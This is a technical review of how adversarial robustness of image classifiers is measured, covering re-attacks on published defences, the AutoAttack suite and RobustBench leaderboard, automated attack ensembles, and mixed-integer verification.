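A test with the training attack measures L̂(θ, f), the same quantity that training has already lowered. A good score could mean that the model is robust or that the attack misses adversarial examples that exist, and the test can't distinguish between the two. The attack fails on new images too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded 86.7% accuracy under FGSM on test images. A bad score would still be informative, but training has made one unlikely.

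Attacks that closely resemble the training attack have much the same problem. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the network. The short range of three 2/255 steps can't explain the rise, because the range was just as short before the collapse.

PGD-10 closely resembles the attack used in TRADES training, with the same number of steps but a different loss. Accuracy under 100-step Auto-PGD was 9.5 points lower than under PGD-10 on Li and colleagues' unstable network, but 0.5 points lower on the regular one. The longer gradient attack thus exposed much of the error in the PGD-10 result on the unstable network, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered accuracy by a further 7 points. Tramèr and colleagues advise researchers to test every defence with both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

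## Published defences attacked again with more effort

Researchers who publish a defence usually attack it themselves and report the accuracy that remains. Sometimes other researchers then attack it harder. Each re-evaluation is a case report on one defence. If the new attack finds more adversarial examples within the same perturbation budget, the published accuracy was too high. If the evaluators strengthened the attack one setting at a time, their results also show what was wrong with the original attack.

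### An ensemble tested with ten short steps

Pang and co-authors trained an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are added together, using an objective that favoured differences between the networks' predictions for the incorrect classes. An image that fools one network should then be less likely to fool the others. They reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual budget, against a PGD attack with ten steps of ε/10.

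Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, started from the released code and weights and strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | Steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 10 | 48.4% |
| PGD, steps three times as long | 10 | 26% |
| The same with 50 steps | 50 | 20% |
| The same with 250 steps | 250 | 10% |
| Three runs of 250 steps | 750 | 7% |
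| Boundary-following attack added | 40 more | 5% |
| Boundary-following attack repeated | not given | 0% |

The largest drop, 22 points, came from lengthening the steps, which took no extra computation. Ten steps of ε/10 cover at most ε, half the width of the ball, whereas ten steps three times as long can cover 3ε. The limited range would also explain why PGD tended to do worse in the original results than BIM, the same attack without the random start. Ten short steps can just reach the edge of the ball from the original image, where BIM starts, but a random start is often too far from the opposite edge.

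Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 lowered accuracy by another 16 points. How much of the drop is attributed to step size and how much to step count depends on which was changed first, because 30 steps of the original length would also have covered 3ε. Together the two changes account for 38 of the 48 points. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training method that would encourage gradient masking, so most of the error seems to have come from an attack that stopped too early.

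Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference. The attack had converged at 10% accuracy, although the true figure was zero. Two more runs from new starting points removed 3 points, and a different kind of attack, by Brendel and Bethge, removed the rest. This attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, far outside the budget, and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. The starting images came from 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.15, fifteen times the budget. Another 20 steps along the boundary found adversarial examples that 750 steps of ordinary PGD had missed.

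The original evaluation used many attacks, but PGD, BIM and a variant with momentum are similar methods, and all three ran for ten steps of ε/10, so their agreement was weak evidence. Another warning sign was that the ensemble scored 30.4% at ε = 0.02, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network.

EMPIR, another ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, takes a majority vote of three networks that compute at different levels of precision. Its developers reported 13.5% accuracy at ε = 0.1 after 40 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1.5% with 100 steps at a smaller budget, ε = 0.031. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so it is also at most 1.5% at ε = 0.1. The new attack also used a different loss, based on the average of the three networks' probabilities, so the extra 60 steps may not explain much of the gap.

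### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for its version of adversarial training. Both figures are the lowest accuracy across a set of targeted attacks, which try to make the network choose one particular wrong class. These attacks used at most ten steps, each no larger than 2/255. From a random start, such an attack can move at most about 63% of the colour values to the limit of the allowed change in the direction they are moving.

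Engstrom and colleagues used the released code and a released network but raised the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100. Accuracy fell significantly, though they don't give the figure. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. The targeted version left 0.6% of images correctly classified and produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6%. The untargeted version left 0.1% correctly classified.

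They also tracked the loss during the attacks. PGD generally needed more steps on the network trained with logit pairing than on an ordinary network, but at 16/255 both ended with roughly 0% accuracy. The training had made adversarial examples slower to find without removing them. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that a model is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

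Kannan and co-authors acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. Their paper describes an Inception v3 network, while the released network was a ResNet. Some of the fall from 27.9% to 0.6% could therefore come from the difference between the networks rather than the difference between the attacks. The change from 20 to 100 steps isolates the effect of the attack, but no figure for it has been published. The Tiny ImageNet tests by Mosbach and colleagues partly fill this gap, because they ran short and long attacks on the same released network.

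Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the training method because its attack aimed at a particular wrong class rather than searching for the most harmful change overall. Mosbach and colleagues later supported this criticism when they found that a network trained against a targeted attack lost far more accuracy between a 10-step and a 400-step test attack than one trained against an untargeted attack.

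### When the direction is wrong

Running the attack for longer helped little against k-Winners-Take-All, a defence by Xiao and co-authors. In each layer, the network keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. Suppose k is 1 and a layer produces 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5. The next layer receives 2.0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 2.1, the next layer receives 0, 2.1 and 0 instead. The gradient at the original image does not reflect this jump. Xiao and co-authors designed the defence this way to make the gradient useless to an attacker.

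On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the original paper reported 13.1% accuracy for a network with ordinary training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training, using attacks with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the few adversarial examples they found seemed to turn up by chance. When they changed an image by up to 0.1% in a random direction, the loss stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again. A gradient computed on one of these plateaus doesn't show how the loss changes beyond it.

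The successful attack took 100 steps. At each step, it estimated the average slope of the loss from 20,000 random perturbations of the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255. Accuracy fell to 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack took a quarter as many steps as the failed one but used about 5,000 times as many evaluations of the network, or two million per image. The extra evaluations went into estimating the direction of each step. Whether plain PGD would succeed with two million steps is an open question.

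Xiao and co-authors had tried to rule out masking with transfer attacks, which create adversarial images on a separately trained copy and then test them on the defended network. Tramèr and colleagues consider this a weak check. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can do little to disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

Adding k-Winners-Take-All to adversarial training also made the network worse. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.16% when k-Winners-Take-All is added. Thermometer encoding had a similar effect. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 80% in its developers' tests, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. In both cases, the training attack was probably too weak to find the images the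 network needed to learn from.

A poorly chosen loss can misdirect an attack as badly as a jagged loss surface can. Another defence by Pang and co-authors trains a network to place the features of each image near a fixed centre for its class. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. PGD with cross-entropy left 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and dividing the logits by a constant lowered this to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attack reduce the distance to each wrong centre in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5%. A literature summary by Talluri reports that the choice of objective also matters for language models, where a new attack objective raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.

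### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposes a defence that combines randomness with a final step awkward for gradient-based attacks. The network receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, and small classifiers attached to different layers each score the classes. A rule called CrossMax then combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from that class's scores, and takes each class's third-highest result as its final score.

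Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and attacked it at 8/255. They used 100 test images from each dataset and averaged ten runs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
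| The same with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered accuracy by 8 and 13 points more than AutoAttack did. Zhang and colleagues think the many steps helped it cope with the random noise. The next drop, of 21 and 12 points, came from attacking a copy of the model with CrossMax replaced by a simple average, then testing the resulting images on the real defence. Athalye and colleagues had found that replacing part of a defence in both the forward and the backward pass worked poorly, but this copy was evidently close enough to the original for the attack to work. The final row combines up to 400 steps, up to 100 gradient samples per step and a different loss, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

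A second attack, with Auto-PGD, shows the effect of the number of steps alone. It also used the copy without CrossMax, along with 100 gradient samples per step and a larger budget early in the run. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy from 15.3% to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.0% to 15.9% on CIFAR-100. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so 100 steps were about enough once the attack had a good direction.

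The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the error to the way the attack chained up to 20 rounds of PGD. Each round limited the change to 8/255, but measured it from the output of the previous round instead of the original image. The total change grew to 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could have reached 160/255 after 20. Nobody had checked that the attack's images were within the budget, a check that is needed before a successful attack can prove a weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected their results.

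With the correct budget, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't contradict the 13.8% figure, because he tested a larger version of the defence with his own attack, and both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as a successful attack. The original paper presents human-interpretable attacks as a side effect of robustness. In a lecture, Fort showed two attacked images and a short list of classes, and the audience mostly agreed with the model's "wrong" answers, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If a change within the budget alters what people see, the model's answer is arguably right. But two images and a short list are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that many of their own perturbations had no such interpretation. They conclude that interpretable gradients are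 not a reliable sign of robustness.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification tries to clean an image before classifying it. It adds random noise to drown out any adversarial change, then restores the image with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in small steps. Computing the gradient through dozens of these steps takes a lot of memory, so evaluators have often approximated it or recomputed it piece by piece.

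Doubts about evaluations of diffusion-based purification defences go back several years. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with averaged gradients was stronger than AutoAttack against these defences. *ADBM* (2024) judged the existing adaptive tests of DiffPure, a well-known defence of this type, insufficient, and used exact gradients with many steps and gradient samples.

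Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes in the gradient code used to attack purification defences. Rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Some programs left out paths by which the image influences the result, and many averaged over too few random purifications. With corrected code, a ten-step attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in earlier work, and lowered the accuracy of GDMP, another purification defence, to 19.53%, compared with 24.53%. The earlier attacks, which used faulty gradients, were weaker even with up to 100 steps.

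The five-point drop for GDMP is less certain than the DiffPure result because Kassis and colleagues tested only 256 images. Their ten steps also did not necessarily take less computation, since part of the improvement came from using more gradient samples per step.

These figures come from a single purification of each attacked image. Suppose a model misclassifies an attacked image in 20% of purifications. It passes a single test 80% of the time, but passes ten tests in a row only 11% of the time. A majority vote over ten purifications would be right at least 96% of the time. Kassis and colleagues also report results under the two stricter-defined rules, for attacks of 100 steps with ten purifications:

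| Defence | Any error counts, earlier gradients | Any error counts, corrected gradients | Majority vote, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | 31.05% | 7.03% | 16.80% |

Only the first two columns show the effect of better gradients, and even there the attack also changed, from PGD to AutoAttack. The difference between 48.05% and 17.19% reflects changes in both the attack and the counting rule.

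Counting any error as a success also gives longer attacks an advantage unrelated to their search. The evaluators purify the image ten times at every step, so a 10-step attack gets 100 chances of a random error and a 100-step attack gets 1,000. If each purification had a 0.5% chance of failing regardless of what the attacker did, the image would survive the short attack 61% of the time and the long one less than 1% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar effect in a randomised MNIST classifier. A few thousand random perturbations brought its accuracy below 50%, mainly because its scores varied so much between runs.

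The earlier gradients in the table come from *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which argues that averaging gradients over all purifications misleads an attack, and that the attack should concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reply that the ordinary attack does just as well with correct gradients. Their majority-vote results mostly support this, with DiffHammer ahead by three images out of 256 on DiffPure and well behind on GDMP. But when any error counted, DiffHammer left 10.16% accuracy on DiffPure, against 17.19% for the ordinary attack. Kassis and colleagues put such differences down to chance, though 18 images is rather a lot to explain that way.

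The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Standard software doesn't compute gradients through that guidance by default, and the original evaluation left them out. It reported an accuracy of 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues included the missing gradients and measured 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 purifications.

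### How common such errors are

Cases like these can't show how often published figures are wrong, because researchers tend to re-test defences that look suspicious. For example, logit pairing's claimed accuracy on ImageNet was seven times that of adversarial training, and *Ensemble everything everywhere* claimed high robustness without any adversarial training. A re-evaluation that confirms the original figure is also less likely to become a paper.

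Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by examining all nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. "Completely" here includes defences left with a little accuracy, such as PixelDefend with 9%. The other two used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy, and a method by Na and co-authors kept 15% at ε = 0.015, where its developers had claimed only 16%.

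Seven out of nine is a high share, but nine defences is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from all defences, the true share could be anywhere between about 40% and 97%. They also date from a time when developers had tested only about a third of new defences with adaptive attacks.

Published robustness figures were still unreliable in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, including two ensembles and k-Winners-Take-All, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one under attack. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas and reported on all of them, so they did not select by outcome. They took only one defence for each idea, however, so the thirteen are more varied than a random sample would be.

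Too few steps were seldom the only problem. Tramèr and colleagues list the themes behind each successful attack. One theme, a better choice of search method or settings, including the number of steps, appears for five of the thirteen defences, but it is the sole theme only for the diverse ensemble. The attacks on the other four also needed a different loss, a different target within the defence or some other change. Both collections consist mostly of new kinds of defence, so they provide little evidence of how inaccurate PGD evaluations are for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

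## Comparisons of many models under a standard set of attacks

When each defence is tested with attacks built specifically for it, the results are hard to compare. In 2020, Croce and Hein put together a fixed set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, and ran it with the same settings on dozens of published models. They present it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Their results indicate how often published accuracies were too high, and whether the loss or the choice of steps was the more common cause.

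### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

Two of the four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD whose only free setting is the number of steps. It starts with a step size η of 2ε, the full width of an ℓ∞ ball, and adds momentum, so that each move also repeats part of the previous one. With P for the projection and g for the gradient, the update is

z = P(xₖ + η · sign(g))

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

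A colour value away from the faces of the ball moves by η at every step if its gradient keeps the same sign. If the sign alternates, the size of the moves settles at 0.6η, so momentum reduces the back-and-forth jumping that wastes steps in plain PGD.

At certain checkpoints, Auto-PGD decides whether to halve η. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the run, and the gaps then shrink by 3 percentage points each time until they reach 6%. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves η if either of these conditions holds:

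- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- η stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

The second condition catches loops. A loop of three small rises in the loss and one large fall can satisfy the 75% rule indefinitely without reaching a new high. After each halving, Auto-PGD continues from the image with the highest loss so far. If it halves the step size η at every checkpoint, η falls from 2ε to ε/128 by the end of the run.

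Auto-PGD's checkpoints depend on the length of the run, so a 10-step run is not the same as the first 10 steps of a 100-step run. The 10-step run can halve its step size after step 3, while the 100-step run keeps a step size of 2ε until at least step 22. The 10-step run can therefore succeed on an image where the 100-step run fails.

### The loss and the other two attacks

One of the Auto-PGD attacks maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). If z_y is the logit of the true class, z_w the highest logit of any wrong class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the highest and third-highest logits overall, then

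DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

If the true class has a logit of 9 and the next two classes have 6 and 3, the ratio is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = −0.5. It stays at −0.5 if every logit is a thousand times larger or if all of them rise by 5, so very large logits can't mask the gradient of this loss. The ratio is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when it is wrong.

The plain difference of logits also shows whether the model is right, but its size depends on the scale of the logits. When Croce and Hein compared the two losses model by model, attacks using the plain difference left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the ratio, and never more than 5 points lower.

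AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the ratio, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Here z_t is the logit of the target class. The attack takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. On 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, these nine runs lowered accuracy further than five untargeted runs from random starts. For a network by Kim and Wang, accuracy was 35.93% under the targeted runs and 48.41% under the untargeted ones.

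The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), tries to minimize the change needed to cause an error rather than maximize the loss within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves the image towards it. It succeeds if the final change is no larger than ε. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so saturated probabilities don't stop it. It also runs for 100 steps against each of nine target classes.

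The gradient-free Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change only if it moves the model's scores closer to a misclassification. In AutoAttack, it gets up to 5,000 queries per image.

The four attacks run one after another, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn into adversarial examples. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish a demonstration with the software for *RobustBench*, their public ranking of robust models, that runs the two Auto-PGD attacks on 50 images. The model classified 46 of them correctly before the attacks. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fooled it on 19 of those, and the DLR version fooled it on one of the remaining 27, which left 26 images, or 52% of the original 50.

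An image that survives all of AutoAttack has gone through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random tries. The four attacks together can lower accuracy more than any one of them alone, because they succeed on different images. On a network by Wang and Zhang, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 31.19%, and all four together reduced it to 29.35%.

### Forty-nine published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 of them trained for robustness in the ℓ∞ norm and six in the ℓ2 norm. Measured accuracy was below the published figure for all but one. The median drop was 3.9 points, but 13 models dropped by more than 10 points, and eight of those by more than 30.

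The exception was a network by Qin and co-authors, for which AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points above the published 52.81%. They had tested it with a variant of PGD that took up to 36,000 steps per image, with 200 steps from each of 180 starting points.

No model had a drop between 9.2 and 11.5 points, so the results fall into two groups. Most published figures were a few points too high, which is roughly what one would expect from an attack that was somewhat too weak. A quarter were badly wrong, and these changed the ranking. The table gives the five highest published figures among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, along with the network of Mądry and colleagues:

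| Network | Published accuracy | Published rank | AutoAttack | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang, network A | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 4 | 36.64% | 16 |
| Wang and Zhang, network B | 58.6% | 5 | 29.35% | 21 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 17 | 44.04% | 10 |

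Zhang and Xu's network went from almost 22 points ahead of Mądry and colleagues' network to almost 8 points behind it. Too few steps can't be the main reason for the reversal, because a 100-step run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left Zhang and Xu's network at 71.40% accuracy, above the published figure. With the targeted DLR loss, its accuracy fell to 37.54%.

The most extreme case is a network by Pang and co-authors, which classified 93.52% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 89.48% under 100 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the targeted DLR attack. Across all 49 models, the cross-entropy attack gave a lower accuracy than the published one in 21 cases, and the DLR attack did so in 45. An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have found nothing wrong with the other 28 published figures.

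### The loss against the step schedule

To separate the effect of the loss from that of the step schedule, Croce and Hein ran both kinds of PGD with each loss on the 43 ℓ∞ models. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. These are the average accuracies:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Difference of logits | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, α = ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

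Replacing cross-entropy with the difference of logits lowered PGD's average by 4.4 points, while replacing the fixed step size with Auto-PGD's schedule lowered it by only 0.8. This comparison slightly understates the schedule's benefit, because the fixed step size was ε/4, the one that most often worked best. The schedule would have helped more if the fixed step size had been a poor choice.

A few models probably account for most of the effect of the loss function. With plain PGD, two networks, one from Atzmon and one from Pang and co-authors, together contributed 2.9 points to the average drop. The gains from the step-size schedule were smaller but more widespread. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and steps of 2ε worked best on those.

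On MNIST, Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient-based attack on all nine models. It reduced the accuracy of a network by Jang and co-authors to 88.00%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it to 93.56%. Such a gap is a sign of gradient masking. Some degree of masking seems to be common among robust MNIST networks, even those with ordinary adversarial training.

Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences in nine combinations of model and budget. They averaged gradients over random draws in three combinations, but not in the other six, where the randomness had little influence. Measured accuracy was below the published figure in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven. Six of the published figures are rough estimates that Croce and Hein made from values at other budgets.

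The 49 models are not a random sample of defences, because Croce and Hein could test only those whose developers had released a network or code, or provided them on request, and several developers did not reply. They had to retrain some of the networks. Some published figures also came from only part of the test set, so small differences may be due to the choice of images. The 49 results are also not independent, since four of the 13 largest drops come from two papers by Pang and co-authors. All the models classify images, and almost all the tests used a single budget. Every gradient-based run used 100 steps, so the comparison can't show how many errors ten steps would have missed.

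### From a test to a public ranking

With *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) turned the fixed test into a public leaderboard. They run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves, at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet. They exclude three kinds of defence: models whose gradients are zero over much of the input space, models with randomness at test time, and models that solve an optimisation problem before they classify. No standard attack works reliably on these, and the alternative, an adaptive attack, takes a lot of work for each model.

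The argument for a fixed test is that it makes results comparable and requires no tuning. An earlier website, RobustML, collected only claims and outside evaluations, and Croce and colleagues say too few people submitted evaluations. A fixed test also does not rely on developers to attack their own defences well.

Some evidence suggests that the test is accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Many researchers have attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and the best and third-best attacks on record in 2021 were only 0.07 points apart. For one MNIST network, AutoAttack's result was within a point of a proven lower bound. Croce and colleagues caution that some attacks may be overfitted to the few commonly used networks.

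AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that follows the rules. Xiao and co-authors' k-Winners-Take-All network had a published accuracy of 52.4%, which fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack. Square Attack had lowered the network's accuracy far more than the gradient-based attacks had, which suggested that 18.50% was still too high. Giving Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other three attacks. In 2021, Xiao's network was the only one on the leaderboard to trigger this warning.

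### Objections to a fixed set

The most serious objection is that developers can fit their defences to the test, even in good faith. A developer who tries twenty variants of a method and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score will favour variants that resist its four attacks, whether or not they are robust. Adversarial training against a weak attack fails in much the same way. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this risk, so they invite others to submit adaptive attacks and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found next to AutoAttack's. For the top model on the 2021 leaderboard, the lowest accuracy found was 66.56%, and AutoAttack's was 66.58%. This small gap is reassuring only if people have tried hard to find stronger attacks.

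AutoAttack also overestimates the robustness of many defences that the leaderboard's rules exclude. The randomised *Ensemble everything everywhere* defence, for example, did far worse under an attack designed for it than under AutoAttack. Developers can still run AutoAttack on a randomised model and publish the result.

Other critics think AutoAttack's four attacks are too few or the wrong ones. *AttackBench* (2025) compared more than 100 attack implementations in 800 configurations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Only a few stood out, and the paper recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. According to Talluri, the two-stage attack from *Imbalanced Gradients* beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

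Talluri also counts a study by Dai and co-authors as evidence against fixed sets of attacks. The study tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing. This objection is weaker, because many of those attacks make changes that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 doesn't allow. The result shows that a good rank on one leaderboard may not carry over to other threat models, but AutoAttack's figures for its own threat model could still be right.

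*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues, conversely, that the test is too strong. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, AutoAttack changes images so much that even simple detectors recognise nearly all of them, so the paper argues that such attacks would rarely work in practice. But AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to. The paper's objection is to the choice of budget, and it gives no reason to think that a model is more robust at 8/255 than its AutoAttack result indicates.

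### Attack sets built by a program

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduces AutoAE, a program that selects the attacks automatically. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the combination of attack and step count that fools the model on the most new images per attack step.

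Suppose attack A fools a model on 40 of 100 images in 100 steps, and attack B on 44 in 200 steps. The program selects A, which gains 0.4 images per step against 0.22 for B. If B would add only 6 new images to A's 40, its gain drops to 0.03 images per step. An attack C that fools the model on 30 images in 100 steps, including 10 that A missed, then adds 0.1 images per step and is selected next. The program therefore favors attacks that differ from those already selected.

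Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same attacks and the same total number of steps. This guarantee is loose, because if the best possible set fooled the model on half of the images, AutoAE's set might fool it on only 32%, and the measured accuracy would be 68% instead of 50%. The guarantee also applies only to the model and images used to build the set.

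The experiments are more convincing. Liu and colleagues built one set of attacks for each norm, using two older networks and at most 1,000 steps per set, and then ran the sets on 45 leading models from RobustBench. In all but one case, the sets did at least as well as both AutoAttack and Composite Adversarial Attack. The latter is an earlier automatic method that starts each attack from the result of the previous one. For 29 models, Liu and colleagues found the lowest accuracy on record.

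The improvements were small, however. On the top CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 66.53%, or three images in 10,000. Among the first ten networks in that ranking, the largest improvement on the previous record was 0.09 percentage points. Either these figures are close to the true robust accuracy, or the attacks all miss the same adversarial examples. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because every attack AutoAE could choose from follows gradients. The set included no gradient-free attack like Square Attack, which exposed the error in Xiao's case.

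### RobustBench in 2026 and newer adaptive tests

RobustBench seems to have become less active. In May 2026, the software page that Croce and colleagues maintain listed 75 robust CIFAR-10 networks for the ℓ∞ norm, none dated after 2024. The best had 73.71% accuracy under attack, and the network of Carmon and colleagues, which came first in the 2020 study, ranked 35th with 59.53%. The three exclusions still applied. The code appears to have last changed between late 2024 and early 2025, according to the *robustbench* page in Ecosyste.ms' index of research software in February 2026. The leaderboard on the project's website includes some networks that the software doesn't, so it may be more up to date.

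Recent adaptive evaluations have mostly tested defences the leaderboard would not accept, such as diffusion purification and the *Ensemble everything everywhere* defence. They confirm that excluding such defences was sensible, but provide little evidence about the models on the leaderboard.

Automation could reduce the expert time that adaptive attacks require. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and co-authors in which AI agents have to break defences on their own. One agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but on only 13% of defences in real research code. With a stronger language model, the figures were 54% and 21%. Agents have improved since then, so these rates are probably out of date. If agents become reliable at this work, the need for expert time, which is the main practical argument for a fixed set of attacks, will be a much weaker one. Evaluators would still need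 a common test to compare models, but they could also run an adaptive attack on each one.

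## Proofs that show how far an attack is from the truth

Fixed and adaptive attacks both give upper bounds on robust accuracy. A verifier is a program that gives a certified lower bound by trying to prove, for each image, that no adversarial example exists within the budget. The true robust accuracy lies between the two bounds, so an attack overestimates it by at most the gap between them.

### The network as a set of constraints

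Many image classifiers alternate weighted sums with ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write such a network as linear constraints for a solver. The weighted sums are already linear. For a ReLU with output y and an input x between l and u, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

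y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

With a = 1 these force y = x, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. Further constraints keep the image inside the ball and require some wrong class to score higher than the true one. The solutions are exactly the adversarial examples in the ball, so if the solver proves that there are none, every attack must fail, whatever its loss or number of steps. Gradient masking doesn't affect this result because the solver doesn't follow the gradient of the loss.

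Take a toy network with one input x, which the attacker can move between −1 and 1. The true class leads the wrong one by

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Each ReLU is either on or off, which gives four cases. At most one ReLU can have a positive output at a time, and that output is at most 1, so the lead never falls below 0.5 and the network is robust.

With n ReLUs there are 2ⁿ cases, but many ReLUs can't switch within a small ball. On one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that an average of only 121 could switch at ε = 0.1. For over 95% of the images, the solver finished without splitting the problem into cases.

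### Bounds pushed through the layers

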